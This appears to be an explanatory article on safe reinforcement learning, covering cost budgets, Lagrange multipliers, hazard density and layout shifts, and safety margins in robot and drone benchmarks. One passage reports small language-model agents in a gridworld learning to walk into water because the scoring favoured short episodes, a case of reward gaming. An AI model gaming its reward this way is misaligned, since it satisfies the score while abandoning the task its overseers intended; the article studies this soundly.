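# Does safety learned around few hazards hold up around many hazards or new ones?

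## Hazards, constraints and the ways deployment can differ from training

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents, such as robots or driving programs, to do a task while keeping the harm they cause within a limit. Researchers do most of this training in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. Once the agent is deployed, the hazards may be closer together, lie in different places, move faster or be of a kind that the simulator never contained. Whether the agent remains safe has to be tested, and it depends a good deal on which of these things changed.

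In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, without being told the correct behaviour. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely and the others less likely. This produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The policy is now usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt, from reset to end. The policy learns about hazards only from those that occur in its training episodes.

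### Reward, cost and budget

The simplest way to discourage accidents is to subtract a penalty from the reward. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable, and the designer cannot easily tell in advance how high the fine must be to prevent this. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car's collision rate falls to that level.

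The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost, a separate number that records safety violations at each step, and a cost budget *d*. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, state the problem like this:

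$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, τ is an episode that the policy produces, and *r* and *c* are the reward and cost at step *t*. 𝔼 is the average over episodes. In Safety Gym the cost is by default 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so the second sum counts unsafe steps. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested algorithms with *d* = 25 in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the benchmark that took over and extended Safety Gym's tasks. With 0/1 costs and episodes of 1,000 steps, that limit allows 2.5% of a robot's steps to be unsafe.

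The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth exactly meets a limit of 25. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object that no such average is acceptable for a robot working next to people. They instead require the probability of ever incurring a cost to be zero.

For generalization, the more important detail is what the average runs over: the episodes of one particular environment, with its own way of placing hazards. Write $J_c(\pi; E)$ for the expected total cost of policy π in environment *E*. The safety generalization gap, measured in cost, is then

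$$J_c(\pi; E_{\text{test}}) - J_c(\pi; E_{\text{train}})$$

and only the training cost appears in the problem that the algorithm solves. A policy can satisfy its constraint perfectly in training while the formula places no limit at all on its cost anywhere else. The zero-probability version has the same gap.

### A robot among hazard zones

Much of the research uses one family of tasks, so this paragraph describes one of them in detail. Safety-Gymnasium's point robot is a small body on a flat floor. One control pushes it forwards or backwards, and the other turns it. Twelve numbers describe its own motion, three each from an accelerometer, a velocity sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. The robot has no map and senses its surroundings through simulated lidar, a ring of 16 readings with a range of 3 units. It has one ring for the goal, one for hazard zones and one for vases, which are small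 fragile blocks. Each lidar detects only one class of object, according to *Objects*, a page of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation.

In the task, called Goal, the robot must drive to a marked spot. At each step it receives a reward proportional to how much closer it has moved, and it earns a bonus for arriving. The goal then moves to a new random location while everything else stays in place. This continues for 1,000 steps, and then the simulator resets and scatters all the objects again.

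A hazard zone is a circle on the floor that the robot can drive through. The shortest route to the goal often crosses one, so the cost is the only reason to take a detour. Safety Gym's default cost is 1 for each step inside a zone. In the formula that Safety-Gymnasium documents, the cost grows with depth, from almost zero at the rim to its maximum at the centre.

The task has three levels. The counts below come from Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page and the code in its *Task Example*, and the densities are calculated by division.

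| Level | Placement area | Hazard zones | Vases | Zones per square unit | Costly objects per square unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 2 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 8 | 1, without cost | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 4 × 4 | 10 | 10, with cost | 0.63 | 1.25 |

Ray and colleagues describe the levels as steps in the density of unsafe elements. That holds for all penalized objects taken together, but in this task the zones are further apart at level 2 than at level 1. The extra difficulty comes largely from the vases. Every level 1 episode contains a vase that the robot can hit without penalty, so a policy trained there has had ample opportunity to learn that vases do not matter. Training at level 1 and testing at level 2 therefore changes the number of zones, their spacing, the size of the arena and whether hitting a vase is penalized, all at once. Newer benchmarks also combine changes.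 In *CRAX*, by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), higher levels have smaller goals as well as more hazards and more kinds of them.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

Researchers call a scene sparse when it holds few hazards, and a signal sparse when it seldom arrives. Ray and colleagues use the second sense for rewards. The robot gets a sparse reward only when it reaches the goal, and a dense reward for every bit of progress.

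The number of hazards doesn't determine how often the agent incurs a cost. A single zone lying across the only route produces costs in nearly every early episode, while a room crowded with hazards produces hardly any once the agent has learned to steer around them. Designers can also make a safety signal dense without adding hazards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid puzzles from DeepMind, includes an island where the agent must stay out of the water and receives its current distance from the nearest water cell at every step.

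LavaGrid, a test world from *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), is at the other extreme. About 94% of the time, the grid contains no lava. When lava appears, the agent cannot see it directly, and stepping on it ends the episode with a negative reward. About 94% of lava tiles are of the most common type, and only 1% are of the rarest. An agent can therefore train for a long time and collect almost no evidence about stepping on the rarest type.

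Knowing that an agent was trained around few hazards doesn't tell us how much it learned about harm, since it may have hit a single hazard thousands of times or almost never. It helps to describe the first case as low hazard density and the second as rare cost signals.

### Five ways the hazards or the agent can change

Test conditions are in-distribution when they come from the same range of situations as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A zero-shot test puts the agent into new conditions with no further training. When it released Safety Gym, OpenAI listed distributional shift among the open problems that interested it most, but the term covers many kinds of change.

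Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction into five parts: the distribution of starting states, how a state becomes an observation, how the policy is turned into actions, how the world responds, and the reward. A shift occurs when at least one of these differs between two conditions. In published benchmarks and in their own grid experiments, the ranking of methods varied with the part that changed, and no method was best under every change. They conclude that a claim of robustness should name the changes tested. A more concrete list is more useful for questions about hazards, because their scheme doesn't treat cost separately and a single change to a hazard can affect several of the five parts.

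*Density* is the number of hazards the agent faces per unit of area or per episode. Putting 16 zones instead of 8 into the same 3 × 3 arena doubles both measures, but they can also move in opposite directions. From level 1 to level 2 of the Goal task, zones per episode rise by 25% while zones per unit of area fall by 30%.

A change of *layout* keeps the same hazards but rearranges them. The lava world built by Leike and colleagues is an early, simple example. An agent has to cross a lava lake by a bridge to reach a goal. It trains on only one map, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. A policy that has learned the route but not to look for lava walks into the lake. The reward captures everything the designers want, so a badly chosen objective can't explain a failure. Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the suite of tasks that includes the lava world,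 and both struggled to reach the maximal return on its robustness problems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models also had strongly negative zero-shot scores on the lava task, but improved steadily once they trained on it.

Leike and colleagues name two ways to solve the lava world. A policy can sense the lava and steer around it, or it can keep as far from the lava as the training map allows, so that a displacement of one cell does no harm. The second solution relies on a safety margin, the clearance a policy keeps beyond the minimum needed to avoid a violation. The researchers deliberately trained the agent on only one map, because with many variants in training the moved bridge would no longer require strong generalization. This makes the test severe and arguably unrepresentative, since an agent that has seen a single map has little reason to prefer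 "avoid lava" over "go this way". Safety Gym, by contrast, generates a new random layout for every episode, which makes it hard to memorize a route. For agents trained this way, another random layout is in-distribution, and a real layout shift requires an arrangement that the generator would almost never produce, such as zones lined up as a wall with one gap.

The properties of hazards, such as size or speed, can also change while their locations stay the same. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark, varies the number of constraints, whether the agent can pass through them, whether they move, and the space they move in. Safety Gym has moving objects called gremlins, and doubling their speed halves the time the robot has to get out of the way. A change in size can be harder to notice. If a sensor reports the distance to the centre of a zone, a large zone produces the same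 readings as a small one, and a path that was safe in training may now enter the zone.

A new *type* of hazard is an object that was absent from training, or present but harmless. The vases that acquire a cost at level 2 are an example. In Safety-Gymnasium, the first difficulty is perception, because each lidar detects only one class of object. The robot can't detect a new type that has no lidar of its own, and if the type does have one, its readings arrive on an input that training never linked to cost.

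The last change is to the *agent's own dynamics*, the way its commands become motion, while the hazards stay the same. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark that can disturb a robot's control inputs, measurements and inertial properties. A heavier robot with the same brakes needs longer to stop, so a clearance that was ample in training may be too small. What the policy implicitly learned about how the robot moves is then out of date, even though what it learned about where the hazards are is still true.

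### Success, violation and harmless failure

After any of these changes, an agent can complete the task within its safety limit, commit a violation, or fail harmlessly by running out of time. One common harmless failure is freezing, where the agent stops or stalls to avoid risk. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) gives agents fifty steps to cross a 5 × 5 grid with one lava cell and one goal. It measures the share of grids solved separately from the share that end in lava, and treats a timeout as an acceptable failure.

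Suppose two agents each solve 80 of 100 new grids. On the other 20, one agent times out and the other walks into the lava. The success rate alone doesn't show which agent needs to be bolder and which should not be used where its mistakes could do harm.

In the robot tasks, the outcomes can also overlap. An episode continues after a violation, so a robot may reach many goals while repeatedly moving through hazards. Ji and colleagues' results for PPO, a common training algorithm that here ignored safety cost, show how much unsafe behavior the reward can hide. They trained a separate agent at each level, so the figures measure how hard the levels are, not how well safety transfers.

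| Robot, Goal task | Reward, level 1 | Reward, level 2 | Cost, level 1 | Cost, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.3 | 26.4 | 48 | 159 |
| Car | 32.6 | 31.6 | 59 | 216 |

Judged by reward, level 2 is hardly different from level 1. The cost more than triples.

Cost alone misleads in the other direction, because a robot that barely makes progress can look perfectly safe. With the four-legged Doggo robot on the level 2 Goal task, PPO earned a reward of 42. The eight algorithms designed to stay within the cost budget earned between 0.02 and 0.28, and seven of them had a cost of zero. It is hard to tell from averages whether the robot stalls in front of the hazards or never learned to walk properly when trained with costs. One of the eight, constrained policy optimization, earned 12.7 at level 1, so it can learn to control this robot.

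Combining everything into one score can even rank outcomes in the wrong order. In the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, an agent loses one point per step and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In the island environment, an agent that wanders until time runs out scores −100 on the visible reward, while one that walks into the water after five steps scores −5. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* reports that the smaller models learned to head for the water, probably because they mistook it for the goal, since entering either one ends the episode, and because the scoring favoured short episodes over long, aimless ones. Their reward rose slightly as they did so. A 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the real goal in one training run, but this result was not consistent across runs.

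## What cost budgets and collision penalties teach an agent

An agent trained under a cost budget learns to be just careful enough to stay within that budget among the training hazards. The optimization gives it no reason to be more careful, and because care usually takes time, the reward discourages it. How safely the agent behaves when the hazards change therefore depends a good deal on how the designer limits the total cost and how far from a hazard the cost begins.

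### How training sets the price of a violation

In the most widely used algorithms for constrained problems, the adjustable fine is a price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, that the agent pays for every unit of cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write the combined problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

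where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, and $J_c$ and *d* are the expected cost and the budget as before. Training goes round a loop:

1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes in the training environment.
2. The algorithm averages the cost of those episodes and subtracts the budget.
3. It moves the price in proportion to the difference, $\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\bigr)$, where η is a small step size.
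4. It adjusts the policy towards more reward minus λ times cost, and the loop starts again.

With a budget of 25 and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.35 when the policy's average cost is 60. If the average later drops to 20, λ falls by 0.05. If λ settles at all, it settles where the average cost equals the budget, or at zero if the agent stays under the budget without any penalty.

The multiplier λ often fails to settle smoothly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare its update to integral control, which adds up past errors. Because λ keeps responding to accumulated error after cost has returned to the limit, it overshoots, and cost swings around the limit. They add terms that respond to the current violation and to its rate of change. Wagner and colleagues point out that with a budget of zero, λ can only rise, because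 cost can't fall below zero. The outcome then depends heavily on λ's starting value.

The multiplier is used only during training. The deployed policy keeps the behavior it learned under the multiplier's final values. If the robot then meets three times as many hazards, nothing in the standard method raises the multiplier in response.

### The same behaviour among more hazards

Suppose an agent passes 10 hazards in a training episode and incurs a cost of 2.5 at each, say by clipping the edge of a zone for two or three steps. The total of 25 just meets the budget. If the agent behaves the same way at each of 30 hazards, the total is 75. A more careful agent that incurs 0.5 per hazard would go from a total of 5 to 15, and would not reach the limit until the fiftieth hazard.

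| Cost per encounter | 10 encounters | 30 encounters | Encounters that use up a budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25 | 75 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 50 |

This example uses invented numbers and treats each hazard as a separate encounter, although hazards close together can make each one harder to pass. It still shows why knowing that an agent "met its budget" tells us little about how it will do in denser scenes, since both agents met theirs. If clipping zones saves time, the algorithm will even favour the agent that later fails.

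The number of hazards in training also affects how careful the policy becomes. With 10 hazards, λ can stop rising once the average cost per hazard falls to 2.5. If the training scenes had held 30, λ would have kept rising until that average fell to 25/30, or about 0.83. With the same budget and algorithm, the agent trained around 30 hazards would be three times as careful at each one.

When hazards are very sparse in training, the cost constraint may have no effect. For example, if each episode has 4 hazards and a reckless agent incurs a cost of 5 at each, its total of 20 is under the usual limit of 25. λ then falls to zero, and the agent trains as if cost didn't exist. Among 30 hazards, the same agent would incur a cost of 150. The level 1 Goal task doesn't have this problem, since PPO, which ignored cost, went well over the limit there. The problem may arise if a designer builds a sparser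 training world and keeps the usual limit.

Tetteh and Fleming came close to isolating the effect of the penalty weight, λ. They trained a separate agent for each of five hazard counts in the point robot's level 1 Goal task, holding λ at 0.06 throughout so that it could not adjust to hazard density. They then ran each agent for 100 episodes.

| Hazard zones | Mean return | Episodes with cost of 25 or less | Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
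|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

From one zone to eight, the agents that learned the task earned nearly the same return, but the share of episodes within budget fell from 90% to 34%. A penalty that was mostly sufficient around one zone was far too low around eight. The two-zone agent is an exception because it never learned to reach goals, which also explains why so many of its episodes stayed within budget. Each row comes from a single training run, and every agent was tested at the density it trained on. The experiment therefore shows how the penalty worked at each density, but not how any one policy would transfer to another.

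The evidence suggests that an agent uses up its cost budget where doing so brings more reward. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that accepts separate budgets for separate kinds of cost. Relaxing only the budget for hazard zones raised the cost incurred in them from 2.66 to 5.89. In a car robot's level 2 Goal task, relaxing only the budget for touching vases hardly changed the cost of touching them (0.34 to 0.38), apparently because contacts were rare anyway. Wagner and colleagues raised the cost limit for a range of standard algorithms from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, the agents became less safe roughly in line with the new limit and earned little extra reward.

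In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) keep updating the weight λ on predicted cost after deployment. Their policy has fixed weights but reads its own history in the new task, and an extra output predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each possible action. At deployment, the method multiplies each action's probability by $e^{-\lambda \hat c}$ and rescales, so a larger λ makes costly actions rarer. After each episode, it raises or lowers λ according to the cost the agent actually incurred. In the three navigation environments, training placed goals and hazards near the centre and testing placed them near the edges. In the other two environments, a running robot had to discover an unfamiliar speed limit. Adjusting λ lowered mean cost in all five environments but also lowered the final return in four.

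This fixes the problem of a frozen penalty weight, but the agent has to exceed its cost budget before it adapts, which matters when hazards are dangerous. The weight, λ, starts each deployment at zero and rises only after an episode has gone over budget. The predictor also looks just one step ahead, and Kwon and colleagues offer no guarantee that the agent will stay within budget. They did not vary hazard density on its own.

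### Limits on averages, probabilities and single steps

A budget on average cost is only one way to write a safety requirement. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) define seven common forms in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The table below compares four that respond differently to a change in hazard density. Its last column assumes that encounters increase from 10 to 30 in an episode of the same length and that the agent behaves at each one as before. For the chance constraint, it also assumes an independent 1% risk of a violation at each encounter.

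| Constraint | Condition | With three times the encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]\le d$ | Cost triples |
| Chance of any violation | $\mathbb{P}[\text{any unsafe step}]\le \delta$ | Probability rises from 9.6% to 26% |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le \xi$ for every *t* | Triples on average over the steps |
| Every step within the limit, with certainty | $\mathbb{P}[c_t\le \xi]=1$ for every *t* | Still holds, if each new encounter resembles a training one |

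A limit on the chance of a violation is usually much stricter than a limit on average cost. Designers can still get a probabilistic guarantee from an ordinary cost budget by making the budget very small, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality given by Wachi and colleagues. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by assigning a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, over the $T+1$ states of an episode, and requiring the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe states to δ. For a 5% chance of any violation, the budget is 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, one five-hundredth of the usual 25.

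An agent that meets the converted budget also meets the requirement behind it, but an agent can meet the requirement and still exceed the budget. For example, an agent that spends 250 steps in a hazard in one of every hundred episodes has a 1% chance of a violation but an expected 2.5 unsafe steps per episode. The conversion makes little difference when hazards become denser. As the table shows, an agent that only just meets a chance limit in training will exceed it when encounters triple.

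Random layouts make some training scenes more crowded than others, and when costs are averaged, low costs in easy scenes can offset high costs in crowded ones. Two policies with the same mean cost produce the same change in λ, however differently their costs are spread across episodes. Tetteh and Fleming found large differences between episodes even without any shift in conditions. On the level 1 Goal task, agents trained with constrained policy optimization averaged a cost of 19, which was within the budget, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. Those episodes may also have been the most crowded, but the published figures don't show whether they were. Three other standard algorithms had much higher returns but exceeded the budget even on average, with mean costs of 47 to 52.

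Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the problem to penalizing cost with the same multiplier, λ, in every state. They argue that in practice this makes an agent too timid in safe places and still unsafe near hazards. Their method requires safety from each starting state separately and trains a second neural network to output a multiplier for each state. This suits denser scenes better because the multiplier can rise near hazards. But the requirement covers only starting states that can occur in training, so it excludes a start in the middle of 30 hazards if training never produces one. The network will still output a multiplier there, and Zhang and colleagues report good generalization to unseen scenarios, so the agent may still be safe without a guarantee.

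Another option is to limit the worst moment of an episode. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, trained simulated drones to fly between pillars and combined the step costs as

$$C=\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}e^{\kappa c_t}\right)$$

For small κ this is close to the average step cost, and for large κ it approaches the maximum. A sum grows with every pillar the drone passes, while a maximum grows only if the drone passes one of them more closely than all the others. The measure also separated colliding from collision-free flights almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.697 for the plain sum. A rival method that limited the sum was hard to tune. With a limit of 5, the drone reached 10% of its goals, and with a limit of 40 it reached 98%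 but flew into a pillar on 93% of flights.

Even so, a limit on the worst step still applies only to the training distribution. Tan and colleagues set theirs at 0.35, but the resulting policy averaged 0.571 on 10,240 test flights. Every test flight had an obstacle between start and goal, whereas training drew starts and goals at random, so many training flights presumably had a clear path. The pillars were no denser than in training, but having more flights that had to deal with them was probably enough to raise the average above the limit.

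Of the requirements in the table, only certainty at every step doesn't depend on the number of hazards, because zero risk at each hazard adds up to zero risk overall. That certainty is hard to achieve. Wagner and colleagues trained eleven algorithms towards zero cost on the level 2 tasks. On the point robot's Goal task, their own method completed 68% of episodes without a violation. Some others reached 85% or more, but their rewards were around or below zero. If an agent has a small remaining risk at each hazard, adding hazards makes a violation more likely, and a finite number of test episodes without a violation can't rule out such a risk.

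### Why a collision penalty leaves no margin

Where cost begins around a hazard matters as much as the size of the cost budget, because it determines how closely the agent passes the hazard when it incurs no cost.

Suppose a robot must get past a pillar, loses a little reward for every step, and is penalised only if it touches the pillar. A wider detour takes more steps and so loses more reward, but the collision penalty is zero whether the robot clears the pillar by 1 mm or 100 mm. The best policy therefore passes as close to the pillar as it can without touching it. If the penalty for contact is small compared with the extra reward lost on the detour, the best policy goes straight through.

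Hao (2026) makes and tests this argument in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. The argument applies well beyond Hao's robot. In the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, an agent incurs a cost when it collides with a hazard or according to how deeply it penetrates one. Neither these costs nor those of Safety-Gymnasium's zones give an agent a reason to keep its distance from a hazard's edge. A positive budget gives it even less reason, since the agent may then take some shortcuts through the zone itself.

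The remedy is to start charging before contact. Suppose the detour costs *a* per unit of clearance, and the agent also pays $w\,(1-m/D)^2$ whenever it comes within a distance *D* of the surface. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

$$m^{*}=D\left(1-\frac{aD}{2w}\right)$$

which is positive as long as *w* is larger than *aD*/2. In this simplified model the agent keeps a real margin, always somewhat less than *D*, because the charge fades to nothing at the outer edge while the detour keeps getting longer. The designer now controls the margin through *D* and *w*. Making the contact penalty larger does not do the same job, since it leaves the region outside the surface as flat as it was.

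The flatness is exact only if the agent can locate the surface exactly. When the obstacle jitters, or the agent's own actions are noisy, a path that skims the surface sometimes hits it, and a heavier penalty then teaches the agent to leave some clearance. But this clearance reflects the noise in training, so it gives no protection against a change that training never contained, such as a thicker pillar.

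### A robot arm and pillars of unknown thickness

Hao tested the argument on a simulated Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. The hand had to reach a target behind two upright pillars, at least one of which always blocked the straight path. The policy received nine numbers giving the hand's position, its velocity and the target's position. It received no information about the pillars. Their nominal positions were the same in every episode, so the policy could learn them by experience, but each pillar also drifted at random by up to 15 mm. Hao trained the policies with pillars of 30 mm radius, then tested them with radii up to 55 mm.

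One group of policies trained with a contact penalty of 0.2 per step, a step penalty of 0.05, and rewards for reaching the target. The other group had the same terms plus the quadratic proximity penalty above, with *D* = 80 mm and a weight of 1.5 per step, and a penalty for rising above the pillars, which a separate control showed to be irrelevant. Each group had 30 training runs, or seeds, and each resulting policy attempted 50 targets. "Safe success" means reaching the target without touching a pillar. Hao also tried a much larger contact penalty as an alternative to the proximity penalty, using 10 seeds for each value.

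| Training signal | Clearance at 30 mm radius | Safe success, 30 mm | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Contact penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Contact penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Contact penalty 0.2 and proximity charge | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

At the training radius of 30 mm, the policies with and without the proximity penalty showed no significant difference in safe success, but they failed in different ways. With the penalty, all failures were timeouts. Without it, 6.5% of episodes involved a collision. When the radius grew to 35 mm, safe success was 94.3% with the penalty and 69.3% without it. A tester who looked only at safe success at 30 mm would have had no reason to prefer either policy.

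Making the penalty 25 times larger changed almost nothing. Making it 50 times larger nearly doubled the average clearance, but only 2 of 10 seeds stayed above 50% safe success at the largest radius, compared with all 30 seeds with the proximity charge. Hao tested no larger penalty and does not rule out that one would work, though it might also outweigh the reward for reaching the target.

The agents with a margin could not adapt to thicker pillars because they had no way to detect the thickness. Each policy traced the same path at every radius, so its distance from the pillar's centre stayed constant, at 77.9 mm with the charge and 39.6 mm without. The margin therefore shrank millimetre for millimetre as the pillar grew, from 47.9 mm to 22.9 mm at the largest size. It was smaller than average for some seeds and targets, and 5.3% of episodes at a radius of 55 mm ended in a collision. The margin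 also made the path about 19% longer, 0.57 m against 0.48 m. Hao also ran a conventional planner that used the same kind of repulsion but had access to the pillars' positions and radius. It kept a margin of about 49 mm at every size and never collided, on paths of 1.22 to 1.46 m.

Agents trained without a proximity charge still collided in 83% of episodes at the largest radius, even when the policy received its offset and clearance from each pillar. Hao tentatively suggests that, at 0.2 per step, the detour wasn't worth taking. The experiment's main weakness is that the simulated hand could pass through a pillar and carry on, so part of the collapse reflects the mild consequences of contact rather than a missing margin. Hao allowed this because, in trial runs where contact ended the episode, agents without the charge collided every time and learned nothing useful.

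The effect also held with two other training algorithms, SAC and TD3, so it is unlikely to be specific to PPO. However, the experiments did not include a constrained method or training with pillars of varied thickness. Because the layout never changed, the result applies only to larger hazards in familiar places. An agent that can't sense the pillars would have no basis for avoiding them in new locations.

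### Charging for speed near obstacles

Azad, Huang and Li (2026), in *ClearNav*, tried a related charge on a drone that sees obstacles through a forward-facing depth camera, and they did vary the number of obstacles. Their starting point was an existing policy whose training already included a penalty for flying towards a nearby obstacle. That penalty ignores sideways motion, so a drone could sweep past a wall at full speed for free. They added

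$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{near}}=\lVert v\rVert\, e^{-2\,\max(0,\;d-\delta)}$$

where *v* is the drone's velocity, *d* its clearance in metres and δ a small distance around the obstacle within which the charge is at full strength. At 4 m/s the charge is 4 inside that distance, 0.54 one metre further out and 0.07 at two metres. The drone can reduce it by slowing down or by keeping away.

On scenes like those in training, this term made no measurable difference. Policies with and without it reached about 99% of their goals, collided on about 1% of flights and averaged 2.5 m/s.

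The full ClearNav policy includes two further changes to the reward, one to point the camera along the route ahead and one to discourage flying sideways. Azad and colleagues compared it with the original policy in 18 unseen scenarios containing 5 to 80 obstacles, with 128 flights per policy in each. Obstacles clustered around the goal, so every route led through them. Collisions fell from 8.2% of flights to 2.9%, and success rose from 90.3% to 97.1%. Five of the scenarios share an arena size and a range of commanded speeds and differ mainly in the number of obstacles:

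| Obstacles | Collisions, original policy | Collisions, ClearNav |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| 60 | 11.7% | 4.7% |
| 80 | 10.9% | 6.2% |

ClearNav collided less often than the original policy at every density where the original had any collisions. But its collision rate kept rising with density while the original's levelled off, and at 80 obstacles the gap had begun to narrow. In the scenario with the tightest clustering, ClearNav collided more often than the original, 10.9% against 8.6%, although it also reached slightly more goals. With 128 flights per cell, differences of two or three percentage points could easily be chance.

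The cause of the improvement is less clear. The two policies differ in three reward terms, and ClearNav also trained with commanded speeds of 0.5 to 10 m/s in its first stage, where the original had 1 to 5 m/s. Broader training could by itself help in unfamiliar scenes. Azad and colleagues therefore ran a control in four of the scenarios, comparing the original policy with a version that added only the penalty for speed near obstacles, with the same commanded speeds for both. Collisions fell from 8.4% to 2.6%, which is good evidence that this term helps but little evidence about the other two. The drones with the penalty still flew faster on average, 2.73 m/s against 2.04, so their advantage can't have come from flying slowly overall. The results include success, collisions and mean speed but not clearance, so the drones may have kept a wider margin, as Hao's arm did, or braked at the right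 moments.

Moving obstacles were much harder for both policies. Over 11 scenarios of 24 flights each, ClearNav collided on 26% of flights and the original on 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.084). In a separate test with obstacles crossing the drone's path, the clearance penalty on its own had no consistent effect. It reduced collisions from 17% to 4% at 1 m/s but increased them from 21% to 46% at 2 m/s, and at 5 m/s both policies collided on about two flights in three. The penalty formula uses only the current clearance and ignores where the obstacle is going. Slowing down beside a wall is sensible, but it may be the wrong response to an obstacle approaching at 5 m/s.

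### When the margin is wider than the gap

Even if margins protect against larger hazards, the drones of Tan and colleagues show that a wider margin is not always better. They trained among four pillars with at least 1.4 m between surfaces, and the policy received every pillar's exact position and radius. One policy learned with the limit on the worst step. Another, from an earlier method called B2N, learned with a fixed penalty based on distance. In familiar scenes, B2N was clearly safer. It never collided, and on 95% of flights it stayed at least 0.665 m from every pillar. The constrained policy stayed at least 0.018 m away on 95% of flights and collided on 0.44%. Both policies reached every goal.

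Tan and colleagues then doubled the number of pillars and let the gaps shrink to 0.5 m. B2N now reached 58.3% of its goals and the constrained policy 99.0%. B2N also went deeper into the pillars when it hit them. At the fifth percentile of clearance, it was 0.383 m inside a pillar, compared with 0.192 m for the constrained policy. It failed in narrow passages and beside goals close to a pillar.

Tan and colleagues conclude that a fixed penalty may need retuning when conditions change. A more specific reason may be the width of the gaps. A drone in the middle of a 1.4 m gap has 0.7 m on either side, just enough for the distance B2N usually keeps, but in a 0.5 m gap it has only 0.25 m. B2N could therefore keep its learned margin at the training density but not in the tightest new passages. Hao's arm did not face this problem because it had room to go around both pillars.

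The constrained policy's 99.0% success rate, though, counts every flight that ended at the goal, even one that passed through a simulated pillar, so it does not measure safety. The fifth-percentile figure means that at least one flight in twenty went 19 cm or more into a pillar. Tan and colleagues suggest giving the policy larger pillar radii than the real ones, which would add clearance without retraining. An operator could then choose the margin for each site, up to the point where the enlarged pillars close the gaps between them.

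## Why many hazards at once are harder than one at a time

The drones that failed in narrow passages had learned a margin too wide for the new gaps. Their failure is one case of a more general difficulty, which comes from the environment rather than the policy. An agent that perfectly avoids each hazard on its own may still be unable to avoid several at once. Once the agent is in such a situation, no safe action is left, so a better penalty can't help.

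### States from which every action ends in collision

In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama define these as states from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle whatever path it follows. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move, so a position that is safe at walking pace may make a collision inevitable at high speed. LaValle's planning textbook, in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 m from a large wall. At low speeds, the region of inevitable collision is about the same as the obstacle itself, but it grows much larger as speed increases. A learning agent can therefore make the decisive mistake well before the training signal records a collision.

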